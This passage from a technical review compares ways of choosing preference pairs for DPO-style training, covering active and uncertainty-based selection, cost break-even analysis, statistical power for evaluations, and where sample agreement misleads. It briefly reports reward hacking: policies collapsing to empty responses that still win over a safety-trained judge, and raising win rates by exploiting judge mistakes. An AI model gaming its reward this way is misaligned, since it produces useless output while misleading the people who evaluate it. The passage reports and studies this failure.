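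Jinnai and Honda sampled 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used one reward model as the judge and two others, Eurus and PairRM, for evaluation. The table shows win rates against the untrained model on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. The number of annotations is the same in every row except the last.

| Selection | Eurus | PairRM |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair, same sampling settings as AEPO | 57.1% | 55.5% |
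| Random pair, best sampling settings | 57.9% | 56.2% |
| AEPO, $\lambda = 0$ | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| AEPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| Best and worst of 128, on 1/64 of the prompts | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Best and worst of 128, on all prompts | 67.3% | 64.2% |

With $\lambda = 1$, AEPO beat random pairs from the same distribution by 3.2 points according to Eurus and 1.4 according to PairRM. Three runs of each method varied by less than a point, so the 3.2-point lead is probably real. Without the diversity term, AEPO did worse than random, presumably because it picked two nearly identical responses. Spending the whole budget on exhaustively comparing responses to a few prompts was worst. The last row used 64 times as many annotations and shows how much better pairs can get when annotation is almost free.

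This comparison is a fairly direct test of choosing pairs by the spread among one policy's samples, because AEPO and random pairing used the same prompts, judge and number of annotations. AEPO used 128 samples per prompt to gain those few points.

### Labelling one pair out of thirty responses

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules on a much larger scale in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected one response from each of 30 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A reward model with 20 small prediction heads scored every response. The average of the heads' scores estimated the response's quality, and their standard deviation estimated the uncertainty. Each rule picked one pair per prompt, a large Qwen model scored the two responses, and the heads were trained on the result before the next batch of 64 prompts. The set of prompts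 was fixed, so the rules chose only the pairs.

Four of the rules use the uncertainty estimates:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a plausible score for each response and takes the highest, then repeats the draw to find a second strong response.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) also draws plausible scores, but pairs a response with a high draw with one that has a low draw.
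- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the uncertainty allows, using the upper limit for one score and the lower limit for the other.

The table compares these with rules that ignore uncertainty. The judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Gains are in points over an 8-billion-parameter starting model. One column gives the policy's average gain after DPO across mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2.0. The last column gives a separately trained reward model's gain on RewardBench 2.

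| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Mean score, chosen and rejected | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.52, 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against another of the four | 4 | 4.75, 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 30 | 4.93, 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 4.55, 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67, 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
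| DTS | 2 | 4.86, 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75, 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71, 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Selecting pairs for uncertainty alone produced a worse policy than random pairing. InfoMax tended to pick responses from small, erratic models, so even its chosen responses were mediocre, and DPO trained the policy to imitate them. InfoMax did not harm the reward model, whose uncertainty it was reducing. DTS failed because it found two excellent responses with little difference between them. The successful rules paired a good chosen response with a poor rejected one, and used uncertainty mainly to explore while looking for a large gap in quality.

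#### How large the savings are

Melikidze and colleagues report that 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the complete original dataset. DRTS and DeltaUCB also beat random pairing by five to seven points on three other collections of prompts when the policy was trained with DPO.

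The main results are somewhat biased in favour of the uncertainty-based rules, because the researchers tuned each rule's settings on the results after training, trying up to 12 combinations, while random pairing had no settings to tune. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average policy gain was 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. But the reward model gains fell to 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 for random pairs.

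The benefit also depends on the training loss. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. SimPO uses no reference model and adjusts for response length.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 |

Random pairs with SimPO beat every selection rule with DPO, so changing the loss helped more than changing the pairs. Most of that improvement came from AlpacaEval 2.0. On the other three tests, random pairs with SimPO gained an average of 5.7 points, while DRTS with DPO gained 8.3. With SimPO, DRTS beat random pairs by only 1.5 points overall, which is about the standard deviation between training runs.

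DRTS's gain also depends on how varied the models are. In one experiment, it was 11.2 points with responses from all 30 models, 9.0 with five large and five small models, and only 1.7 with the 15 largest. Eight samples from a single policy probably vary in quality much less than responses from 30 models do, so a developer who pairs on-policy responses should not expect the same savings.

Melikidze and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's original labels as scores from a judge model, although Guo and colleagues call them human annotations. The result for the top 10% of prompts is therefore probably about needing fewer labels from a model rather than from people.

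### When selection pays for itself

Uncertainty-based selection reduces the number of labels needed, but it uses more computation because it samples many responses that nobody labels. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts and the budget for 200 labels. Random selection picks 200 prompts and samples two responses to each. Uncertainty-based selection samples eight responses to all 1,000 prompts, ranks the prompts by how much their responses disagree, and sends one pair from each of the top 200 to the judge.

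| | Random | Uncertainty-based |
|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled | 400 | 8,000 |
| Labels bought | 200 | 200 |

With the same number of labels, selection always costs more, so it has to produce a better model. A fair comparison asks how many random labels, $N$, would produce an equally good one. If a response costs $g$ and a label costs $L$, the two approaches cost the same when

$$8{,}000g + 200L = 2Ng + NL, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{8{,}000-2N}{N-200}\,g$$

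The table gives this break-even price for several rates of saving. The middle two rates come from *Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, and the last, five sixths, is the rate Melikidze and colleagues report. The dollar figures assume that sampling a response costs $0.001.

| Labels saved by selection | Equivalent random labels | Break-even price of a label, in responses | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
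| 0% | 200 | none | none |
| 10% | 222 | 340 | $0.34 |
| 33% | 299 | 75 | $0.075 |
| 68% | 625 | 16 | $0.016 |
| 83% | 1,200 | 5.6 | $0.006 |

The last row needs 200 prompts beyond the original 1,000. A label costs $0.33 if the annotator earns $20 an hour and takes a minute per comparison. At that price, selection that saves a third of the labels cuts the total cost from about $100 to $75, while selection that saves a tenth roughly breaks even. If a model can judge a pair for $0.005, selection costs more than it saves in every row.

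If retraining between rounds costs $20 more than a single training run, the break-even price for a saving of a third rises by $0.20 per label. Sampling fewer responses lowers the break-even price. A rule that needs only two responses per prompt, such as the implicit reward gap, samples 2,000 responses in total and breaks even when a label costs as much as 14 responses, instead of 75. A semantic entropy probe that reads only the prompt needs no samples from the prompts it rejects, so after the cost of fitting the probe, any saving in labels is a net saving.

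The same calculation can be done for ActiveUltraFeedback, where generating all the responses took about 600 GPU hours and judging them all would take another 600. Random pairing needs only two of the 30 responses per prompt, which take about 40 hours to generate and 40 to judge. Selecting pairs for a sixth as many prompts (10,000) takes about 99 hours to generate the responses, 5 to run the selection and 7 to judge the pairs. The total is about 110 GPU hours for selection and 80 for random pairing, not counting training, which is shorter with selection. The two methods would use equal GPU time if labelling a pair took about 4.5 seconds, but the Qwen judge took about 2.4.

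## Comparing selected pairs with random pairs

Selecting pairs is only worthwhile if random pairs would produce a worse policy. A fair test compares two policies whose training differs only in how the developer selected the pairs. Both training runs use the same prompts, pool of sampled responses, judge, number of pairs and number of training steps.

These conditions are easy to meet in a single round of training. Over several rounds, each policy samples its own responses, so the two pools differ after the first update. The developer can then hold only the sampling settings constant. The final difference therefore includes any effect the rule had on later pools.

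### Control arms

Different control arms answer different questions.

| Control arm | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Two responses drawn at random for each selected prompt | Does it matter which responses form the pair? |
| Random prompts | Prompts drawn at random, with pairs formed by the usual rule | Does it matter which prompts go to the judge? |
| Shuffled weights | The same pairs and weights, with the weights reassigned at random | Does it matter which pairs get the high weights? |
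| Highest against lowest reward | The best and worst responses according to a reward model | Does the rule improve on ordinary reward scores? |

Suppose a method that selects both prompts and pairs beats fully random data by four points, but beats random pairs on the prompts it selected by only one. Three of the four points then come from the choice of prompts, and the developer could choose pairs at random and lose only one point.

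Shuffling the weights across pairs keeps their average and spread, and so any effect these have on the size of the updates. *SP^2DPO* (2026), in which a language model sets DPO's $\beta$ separately for each pair, includes a similar control that uses random values. Random values are a fair control only if they have the same distribution as the real ones, which shuffling guarantees.

Comparing a selection rule only with training on the full dataset does not show whether the rule beats random selection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained five models with DPO on a full dataset and on random subsets containing 52% to 64% of it. The average win rate against the starting models was 70.1% with all the data and 69.6% with the random subsets. A selection rule that matched the full dataset with 60% of the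 pairs would therefore have done little better than random selection.

Beating another selection rule is also weak evidence that a rule works. Guo and colleagues found that selecting by preference variance did about one point better on average than selecting by the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, but the experiment didn't include random selection, so it can't show whether the gap rule is better than random.

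### How many comparisons a test needs

Most of the gains in this literature are between one and five points, which a typical test set is too small to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test prompts $n$ needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two models:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}$$

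The two $z$ values set the error rates. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The term $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the difference between the models' expected scores. The other two terms are the variance from sampling $K_A$ and $K_B$ responses to each prompt.

A single comparison with a win probability near 50% has a variance of 0.25. If the two policies are tested on separate prompts, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and detecting a two-point difference takes

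$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

comparisons for each policy.

| True difference in win rate | Comparisons per policy |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 4,360 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

The smallest difference that the test would detect with 80% power is 7.0 points with AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 prompts and 20 points with 100 prompts.

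Testing both policies on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because some prompts are easier to win than others. If win probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, and the two policies' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the number falls from 9,800 to about 8,200. Sampling ten responses per prompt from each policy reduces it further, to about 2,300, though the judge has to make more comparisons in total.

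Comparing the two policies' responses directly takes fewer comparisons than testing each policy against a common opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that wins 52% of comparisons with the opponent would also win 52% against a policy that wins 50% with that opponent. Telling 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 direct comparisons in total, or 19,600 when each policy is compared with the opponent on separate prompts.

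All these figures assume independent prompts. Test questions about the same passage, or from the same conversation, carry less information than independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error.

Extra test prompts cannot remove the variation between training runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separates noise caused by the random seed from noise caused by the order of the training data, and measures each as the standard deviation across repeated runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds, which changed the initial values of the trainable parameters and the order of the data. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

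If win rates have a standard deviation of two points between runs, detecting a two-point difference between methods takes about 16 runs of each, even with unlimited test prompts. With a standard deviation of one point, it takes about four. Few studies of preference pairs repeat each run more than three times. For large models, *Signal and Noise* recommends estimating this variation from the last few checkpoints of one run, which takes less compute but gives a rougher estimate.

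### Active selection against random pairs

In a broad test of uncertainty-based selection, Oh and colleagues compared random pairing with the two-step version of Muldrew and colleagues' method, which selects prompts by predictive entropy and then pairs by the gap in implicit reward. They repeated every run three times. The comparison measures the combined effect of the two steps.

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned four policies (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) on chosen responses, then ran 625 steps of DPO on each with newly sampled responses. They took 10,000 examples each from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and from UltraFeedback.

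The judge was one of three reward models or one of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. Of the reward models, DeBERTa was chosen for being weak, Skywork was strong, and Beaver was trained to score safety. The same judge labelled the training pairs and measured the win rate against the policy before DPO, so a policy could raise its win rate by exploiting the judge's mistakes. To detect this, Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

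The table averages their results over the three smaller policies. The row for all three GPT-5 judges instead averages the results for Qwen2.5-7B over the judges. Each cell gives the figure for random selection, then for active selection.

| Data and judge | Win rate (%) | Change in benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 67.1, 74.6 | −3.6, −0.3 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 83.5, 96.9 | −9.7, −1.1 |
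| Harmlessness, Skywork | 70.5, 69.0 | +0.6, −0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 79.7, 70.0 | +0.3, +0.9 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 92.7, 86.9 | +1.4, +1.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | 75.0, 68.3 | +0.1, −0.2 |
| UltraFeedback, three GPT-5 judges | 55.4, 49.9 | +0.1, 0.0 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 77.4, 56.4 | +1.1, −2.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 47.2, 57.0 | −9.8, −6.5 |

Active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection, which had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, judge and policy, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. On UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B showed no improvement by this measure after 625 steps of training on actively selected pairs, winning only about half its comparisons with the model before training. The same policy trained on random pairs won 55%.

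With three runs per method and a standard deviation of two points between runs, a single combination can reliably show only differences of nearly five points or more, so the experiment cannot rule out that active selection gains a point or two in any one case. But random selection did better by 3.4 to 18.7 points in all the results with GPT-5 judges, which makes a small gain from active selection unlikely there.

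#### Runs that collapsed

The three rows in which active selection had the higher win rate are also the rows in which random selection lost the most benchmark accuracy. In the clearest case, Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge on harmlessness, random selection lost an average of 9.55 points of accuracy (standard deviation 15.90), while active selection gained 0.06 (standard deviation 0.36). The figures for random selection would fit one run in three losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing.

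Oh and colleagues tracked the responses in one collapsing run with this policy and judge. The responses averaged 206 characters at the start, but 15 of 16 test responses were empty after 300 steps, and all 16 were empty after 500. The win rate still rose above 70%, presumably because the judge was trained to score safety and an empty response cannot be harmful. In another case, Llama-3.2-3B trained with the DeBERTa judge answered a question about naphthalene by discussing an election.

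Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance where training is fragile, but it did not reliably prevent large losses. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, both random and active selection lost more than nine points on average with Gemma-2B, and again with Qwen3-1.7B. Across all 27 combinations, average losses above nine points occurred six times with random selection and three times with active selection. If each of these losses reflects one failed run, random selection failed in six of 81 runs and active selection in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Monitoring response length and benchmark accuracy during training would probably catch such failures with less computation than active selection requires.

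#### Cost

One cycle of selecting data and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection, a ratio of 20.2. The active version has to generate a larger pool of responses and compute their entropies and implicit rewards.

The relative overhead of active selection would be smaller with human judges. If each cycle supplies one batch of 64 pairs, the extra 172 seconds come to 2.7 seconds of GPU time per label, while a person might take a minute to compare two responses. The overhead matters here mainly because the method produced no gain to justify it.

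#### Possible explanations

Oh and colleagues attribute the result to strong pretraining. They argue that it already gives modern models most of what they need, so preference training mainly adjusts style, and almost any on-policy pair is enough for that. This fits Muldrew and colleagues' earlier success in selecting pairs for models of about 800 million parameters, and Melikidze and colleagues' finding that selection helped much less when the pool contained only large, capable models. Oh and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for example by comparing policies of the same size with different amounts of pretraining.

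Smaller updates might also explain the results. Pairs with a large gap in implicit reward usually produce smaller DPO updates, so a policy trained on actively selected pairs may move less far from the reference model in the same number of steps. This would lower its win rate and make it less likely to collapse. Comparing it with the policy trained on random pairs at the same distance from the reference model, rather than after the same number of steps, would test this.

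The study tested only one selection method, which ranked prompts by predictive entropy, a measure that varied wording can raise. It did not test semantic entropy, vote share, or the gap-only version that Muldrew and colleagues recommend. Oh and colleagues add that their policies had at most 7 billion parameters and that they did not test programming or long reasoning problems.

### Comparisons in which selection won

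Selection has done better on problems with known answers. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) samples eight responses per problem and uses their vote shares to help decide which pairs GPT-5 labels. GPT-5 labels 300 pairs per round and also sees the correct answers. Some of these pairs come from the problems where the most common answer has the smallest share of votes, and others from high-agreement problems that look unlike those the model has already solved. The remaining high-agreement problems enter training with their votes as labels, along with new problems that the model writes.

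The table shows the accuracy of Llama3-8B after four rounds. WebInstruct contains physics problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.53 | 4.62 | 7.69 |
| Random pairs | 34.57 | 12.07 | 9.62 |
| Highest entropy | 36.56 | 12.94 | 10.11 |
| Entropy and preference certainty | 39.41 | 13.07 | 14.87 |
| CoAct's selected pairs only | 36.38 | 11.95 | 13.53 |
| Full CoAct | 43.58 | 14.46 | 15.97 |

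The full method beat random pairs by an average of 5.9 points, but it also trained on more data. When it trained only on the pairs that GPT-5 labelled, the lead fell to 1.9 points, so about two thirds of the gain came from the additional pairs. The 1.9-point lead is the closest available estimate of how much selecting by vote share improves on random selection, but it comes from single figures without error bars.

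Combining entropy with preference certainty did better, beating random pairs by an average of 3.7 points in the table. For Qwen3-4B, the same rule gained 1.0 point on GSM8K and 8.4 on WebInstruct but lost 0.7 on MATH. Xu and colleagues attribute the rule to Muldrew and colleagues, but describe it as favouring pairs on which the model's preference is uncertain. The original rule favours pairs on which the preference is certain, so either the description is wrong or Xu and colleagues tested a different rule.

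The methods differed less when the model was already strong, partly because it had little room to improve. On GSM8K, the best and worst methods were 9.0 points apart for Llama3-8B and 1.3 points apart for Qwen3-4B, which started at 88.4%.

Rules applied after labelling can beat random selection by more. Zhang and colleagues dropped pairs with very high or very low implicit reward margins, and pairs with extreme values on a second measure, which compares the policy's loss with that of a model trained on a separate validation set. Policies trained on the remaining pairs averaged a win rate of 79.1%, compared with 69.6% for policies trained on random subsets of the same size. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on only the dropped pairs gave a win rate of 64.3%. Because this method uses the labels, it can remove mislabelled pairs but cannot reduce the number of pairs that need labelling.

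Other selection signals have given mixed results. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), training on prompts whose responses had high average scores generally worked better than training on a random third of the data, and also better than training on the third with the most variable scores. In *Less is More* (2025), selecting pairs by the Skywork reward model's score margins worked less well than random selection on Anthropic's data. The paper attributes this to the reward model having to score unfamiliar kinds of responses.

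### Highest against lowest reward

A developer with a reward model can score every response and pair the best with the worst, which is a more demanding comparison than random pairing. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this method in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, using UltraFeedback prompts and the ArmoRM reward model. One of their baselines is random pairing, where they sampled two responses and marked the one with the higher reward score as chosen. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

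| Model | Before DPO | Random pair | Best and worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.50 | 10.69 | 16.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.90 | 15.12 | 16.03 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 31.86 | 45.23 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63 | 21.97 | 30.96 |

Choosing from five responses instead of two raised the win rate by an average of 7.3 points, more than doubling the gain from DPO. A developer who has the resources to score every response can therefore improve on random pairs without much difficulty.

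When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs of the best and worst responses, its win rate rose from 45.2% with five samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Xiao and colleagues traced the decline to the rejected response. They treated the scores for each prompt as normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and picked seven responses: those with the highest and lowest scores, and those with scores nearest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, using 200 samples per prompt.

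Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ was the best choice in most cases. A follow-up with 400 samples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows the pattern:

| Position of the rejected response | Win rate, chosen response has the highest score | Win rate, chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| $\mu$ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
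| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42 | none |

When the chosen response had the highest score, moving the rejected one from $\mu-2\sigma$ to the mean changed the win rate by less than a point. Rejected responses from a wide range of scores therefore work well, and it is most important to avoid the very worst response and any that is nearly as good as the chosen one.

Xiao and colleagues found that pairs containing the lowest-scoring response reached the lowest training loss but gave a worse policy than pairs with a rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$. They argue that the lowest-scoring responses are outliers, and that the large difference in reward saturates the DPO loss. But the DPO loss depends on the policy's implicit rewards, not on the reward model's scores. Their training curves support a simpler explanation, which is that the lowest-scoring responses may be so obviously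 bad that the policy learns to reject them without learning much else.

In practice, Xiao and colleagues use the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as an approximation of $\mu-2\sigma$, although it averages $\mu-1.16\sigma$ for a normal distribution. This difference should matter little because the good region is wide. With this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

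Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% with 400 samples and the rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$. Xiao and colleagues measured 45.2% for the five-sample baseline, but the researchers who introduced it reported 48.2%. The two implementations of the same recipe therefore differed by 3.0 points, almost as much as the 3.9-point gain from using 80 times as many samples.

Researchers should compare a new selection rule with the strongest version of best-against-worst pairing. With hundreds of samples per prompt, a rule could beat pairs of the best and worst responses just by avoiding the lowest-scoring responses. Pairing the best response with the worst of five removes that advantage.

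### The main studies side by side

The results in this table come from different tests and scales, so they are not comparable between rows. A positive number means the method did better than random selection, unless the row lists another baseline. The last column gives the source of the training labels.

| Study | Signal | Use | Random arm | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Predictive entropy, implicit reward gap | Choose prompts and pairs | Yes | +1 to +6 points with the gap alone | GPT-4 |
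| Oh and colleagues | Predictive entropy, then implicit reward gap | Choose prompts and pairs | Yes | Random ahead in 17 of 27 cases | Reward models, GPT-5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Vote share | Choose pairs to label | Yes | +1.9 points from selection alone | GPT-5 with known answers |
| Guo and colleagues | Preference variance | Choose prompts | Yes | +1.9 points | Reward model |
| REAL | Distance between embeddings | Choose pairs | Yes | +3.5 points, within the margin of error | Existing labels |
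| Jinnai and Honda | Similarity of embeddings | Choose pairs | Yes | +1.4 or +3.2 points | Reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Uncertainty and gap in predicted reward | Choose pairs | Yes | About +8 points with DPO, at most +1.5 with SimPO | Qwen model |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reward score | Form pairs | In effect | +7.3 points with five samples | Reward model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Loss difference, implicit reward margin | Filter labelled pairs | Yes | +9.5 points | Existing labels |
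| ScPO | Vote share | Form and weight pairs | No | +1 to +2.5 points over equal weights | None (votes) |
| UDASA | Embedding spread, entailment, safety | Form and order pairs | No | Ahead of three other methods | None (scoring models) |
| Conformal Feedback Alignment | Conformal prediction sets | Weight pairs | No | +1.0 point over plain DPO | GPT-4, AlpacaFarm |

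## When agreement among samples misleads

Selecting pairs by agreement can be worse than pairing at random. If agreement stops indicating which answers are right, or which prompts are hard for the model, a selection rule can fill the training data with bad labels while its own scores keep improving.

### Shared errors

When a model repeats the same wrong answer in most of its samples, ScPO marks that answer as chosen and gives the pair a high weight.

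*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question 64 times. Voting over the 64 answers was less accurate than a single response on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

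These results are compatible because voting amplifies a model's most common answer, right or wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote is almost never right, so accuracy on that question falls by about 20 points. If it instead gives the right answer 60% of the time, accuracy rises by about 40 points. On a hard test, voting can therefore produce many small losses and fewer, larger gains.

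For preference pairs, it matters more whether high agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. The table groups the questions by the vote share of the most common answer.

| Vote share | Qwen: questions | Qwen: answer correct | Llama: questions | Llama: answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

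Bahuguna concludes that agreement does not track correctness. That is true of Llama, which does little better than guessing on this test and whose three agreement groups differ in accuracy by less than their sampling error. For Qwen, the group with the highest agreement is 25 points more accurate than the middle one, about three standard errors, so near-unanimity is some evidence of correctness. Even so, almost half of the majority answers in that group are wrong.

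ScPO's usual threshold of half the votes would keep 142 of the questions for Qwen and 119 for Llama. The chosen answer would be right on 38% of Qwen's questions and 32% of Llama's. The remaining pairs would not all be reversed, because the rejected answer can also be wrong. If the rejected answer is as likely to be right as the other losing options, chosen answers would be right more often than rejected ones by about 17 percentage points for Qwen and 9 for Llama. Both gaps are smaller than ScPO's 18-point gap on MATH with no effective threshold, where training raised accuracy by only one point.

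Token probabilities did not reveal the shared errors. Token entropy averaged over a whole solution mostly reflects the prose. The solutions averaged 602 tokens, only one of which gave the answer, and leaving that token out changed the average entropy by less than 0.001 nats. Bahuguna therefore looked at the answer token alone and measured its margin, the log-probability of the option the model gave minus that of the best alternative. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct responses had a margin above 10 nats, compared with 76.2% of incorrect ones. Preference pairs compare responses to the same prompt, and among responses to the same question, the margins of correct and incorrect responses did not detectably differ. Responses that contradicted the majority still had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, which corresponds to odds of several hundred million to one.

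Stronger models make fewer errors, but those errors can be just as stable. Bahuguna cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions correctly about nine times in ten. On 60% of the errors, the model's answers stayed at least 80% consistent when the researchers reworded the question. The two models also shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, so using one to check the other would miss many of these errors.

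#### When wrong labels cancel out

The damage from wrong labels depends on whether they push the policy in the same direction on different prompts. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $B$ prompts have wrong labels. If the resulting errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon B}$, while the correct signal grows in proportion to $B$, so using four times as many prompts halves the relative error. If the errors share a direction, their sum grows in proportion to $\varepsilon B$, and adding prompts does not reduce the relative error.

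Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote errors in mathematics mostly cancel out. To show how random errors differ from systematic ones, they deliberately corrupted correct rewards. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule, penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine with the true update fell to 0.29. At 30% it was −0.13, so training would have moved the policy slightly away from correct answers. A model that always fails to convert units could make systematic errors like these.

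Training can even correct majority errors that do not all push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues tracked 66 difficult test problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 training steps on majority labels for other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But their method draws new prompts at every step, while ScPO trains on the same pairs ten times, which gives errors on individual prompts more chance to accumulate.

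Detecting errors that a model's samples share requires evidence from outside those samples, such as known answers, program execution or a judge with access to references. Labelling only the prompts on which samples disagree misses these errors, so some labels should go to prompts with high agreement, as in CoAct.

### Lost diversity

Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Preference training tends to make responses more alike, so ten samples from a trained model for the same prompt may all give one answer in different words, whether or not it is right. Voting then leaves no response to reject. Semantic entropy is zero, so a rule that sends uncertain prompts to a judge would skip this prompt.

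In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten responses to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Grouping the responses by shared letter pairs put all ten in a single cluster on 40% of the questions, and grouping them by embeddings did so on 79%. Measures of spread over clusters do no better than chance on such questions, while the average token entropy of one response had an AUROC of 0.603 on the 40% identified by letter pairs. Lost diversity is only part of the problem on this test, since semantic entropy still reached an AUROC of only 0.572 on the other 60% of questions.

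The size of the effect depends heavily on how the responses are clustered. On a subset of 200 questions, entailment models, the usual tool for semantic entropy, put all responses in a single cluster on 6% to 9% of questions, while clustering by letter pairs did so on 28.5%. On the first 50 of those questions, with responses from Mistral-7B, two embedding models gave rates of 78% and 92%, but their cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu regards this as independent confirmation that diversity is low. The low correlation is also a warning about choosing prompts this way, because which prompts appear to have varied responses depends on the embedding model.

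Short responses also make it more common for all the responses to a question to fall into a single cluster. When Liu raised the length limit from 40 tokens to 200 on 50 questions, the share of questions with only one cluster fell from 32% to 8%, with clustering based on letter pairs.

Liu compares the same model at different stages of training and attributes the loss of diversity to DPO. The table gives results for 200 questions, grouped by letter pairs.

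| Model and stage | Questions with one cluster | Average clusters among ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before post-training | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, after all post-training | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, before post-training | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B, after DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before post-training | 0.0% | 9.46 |
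| Llama-3.1-8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

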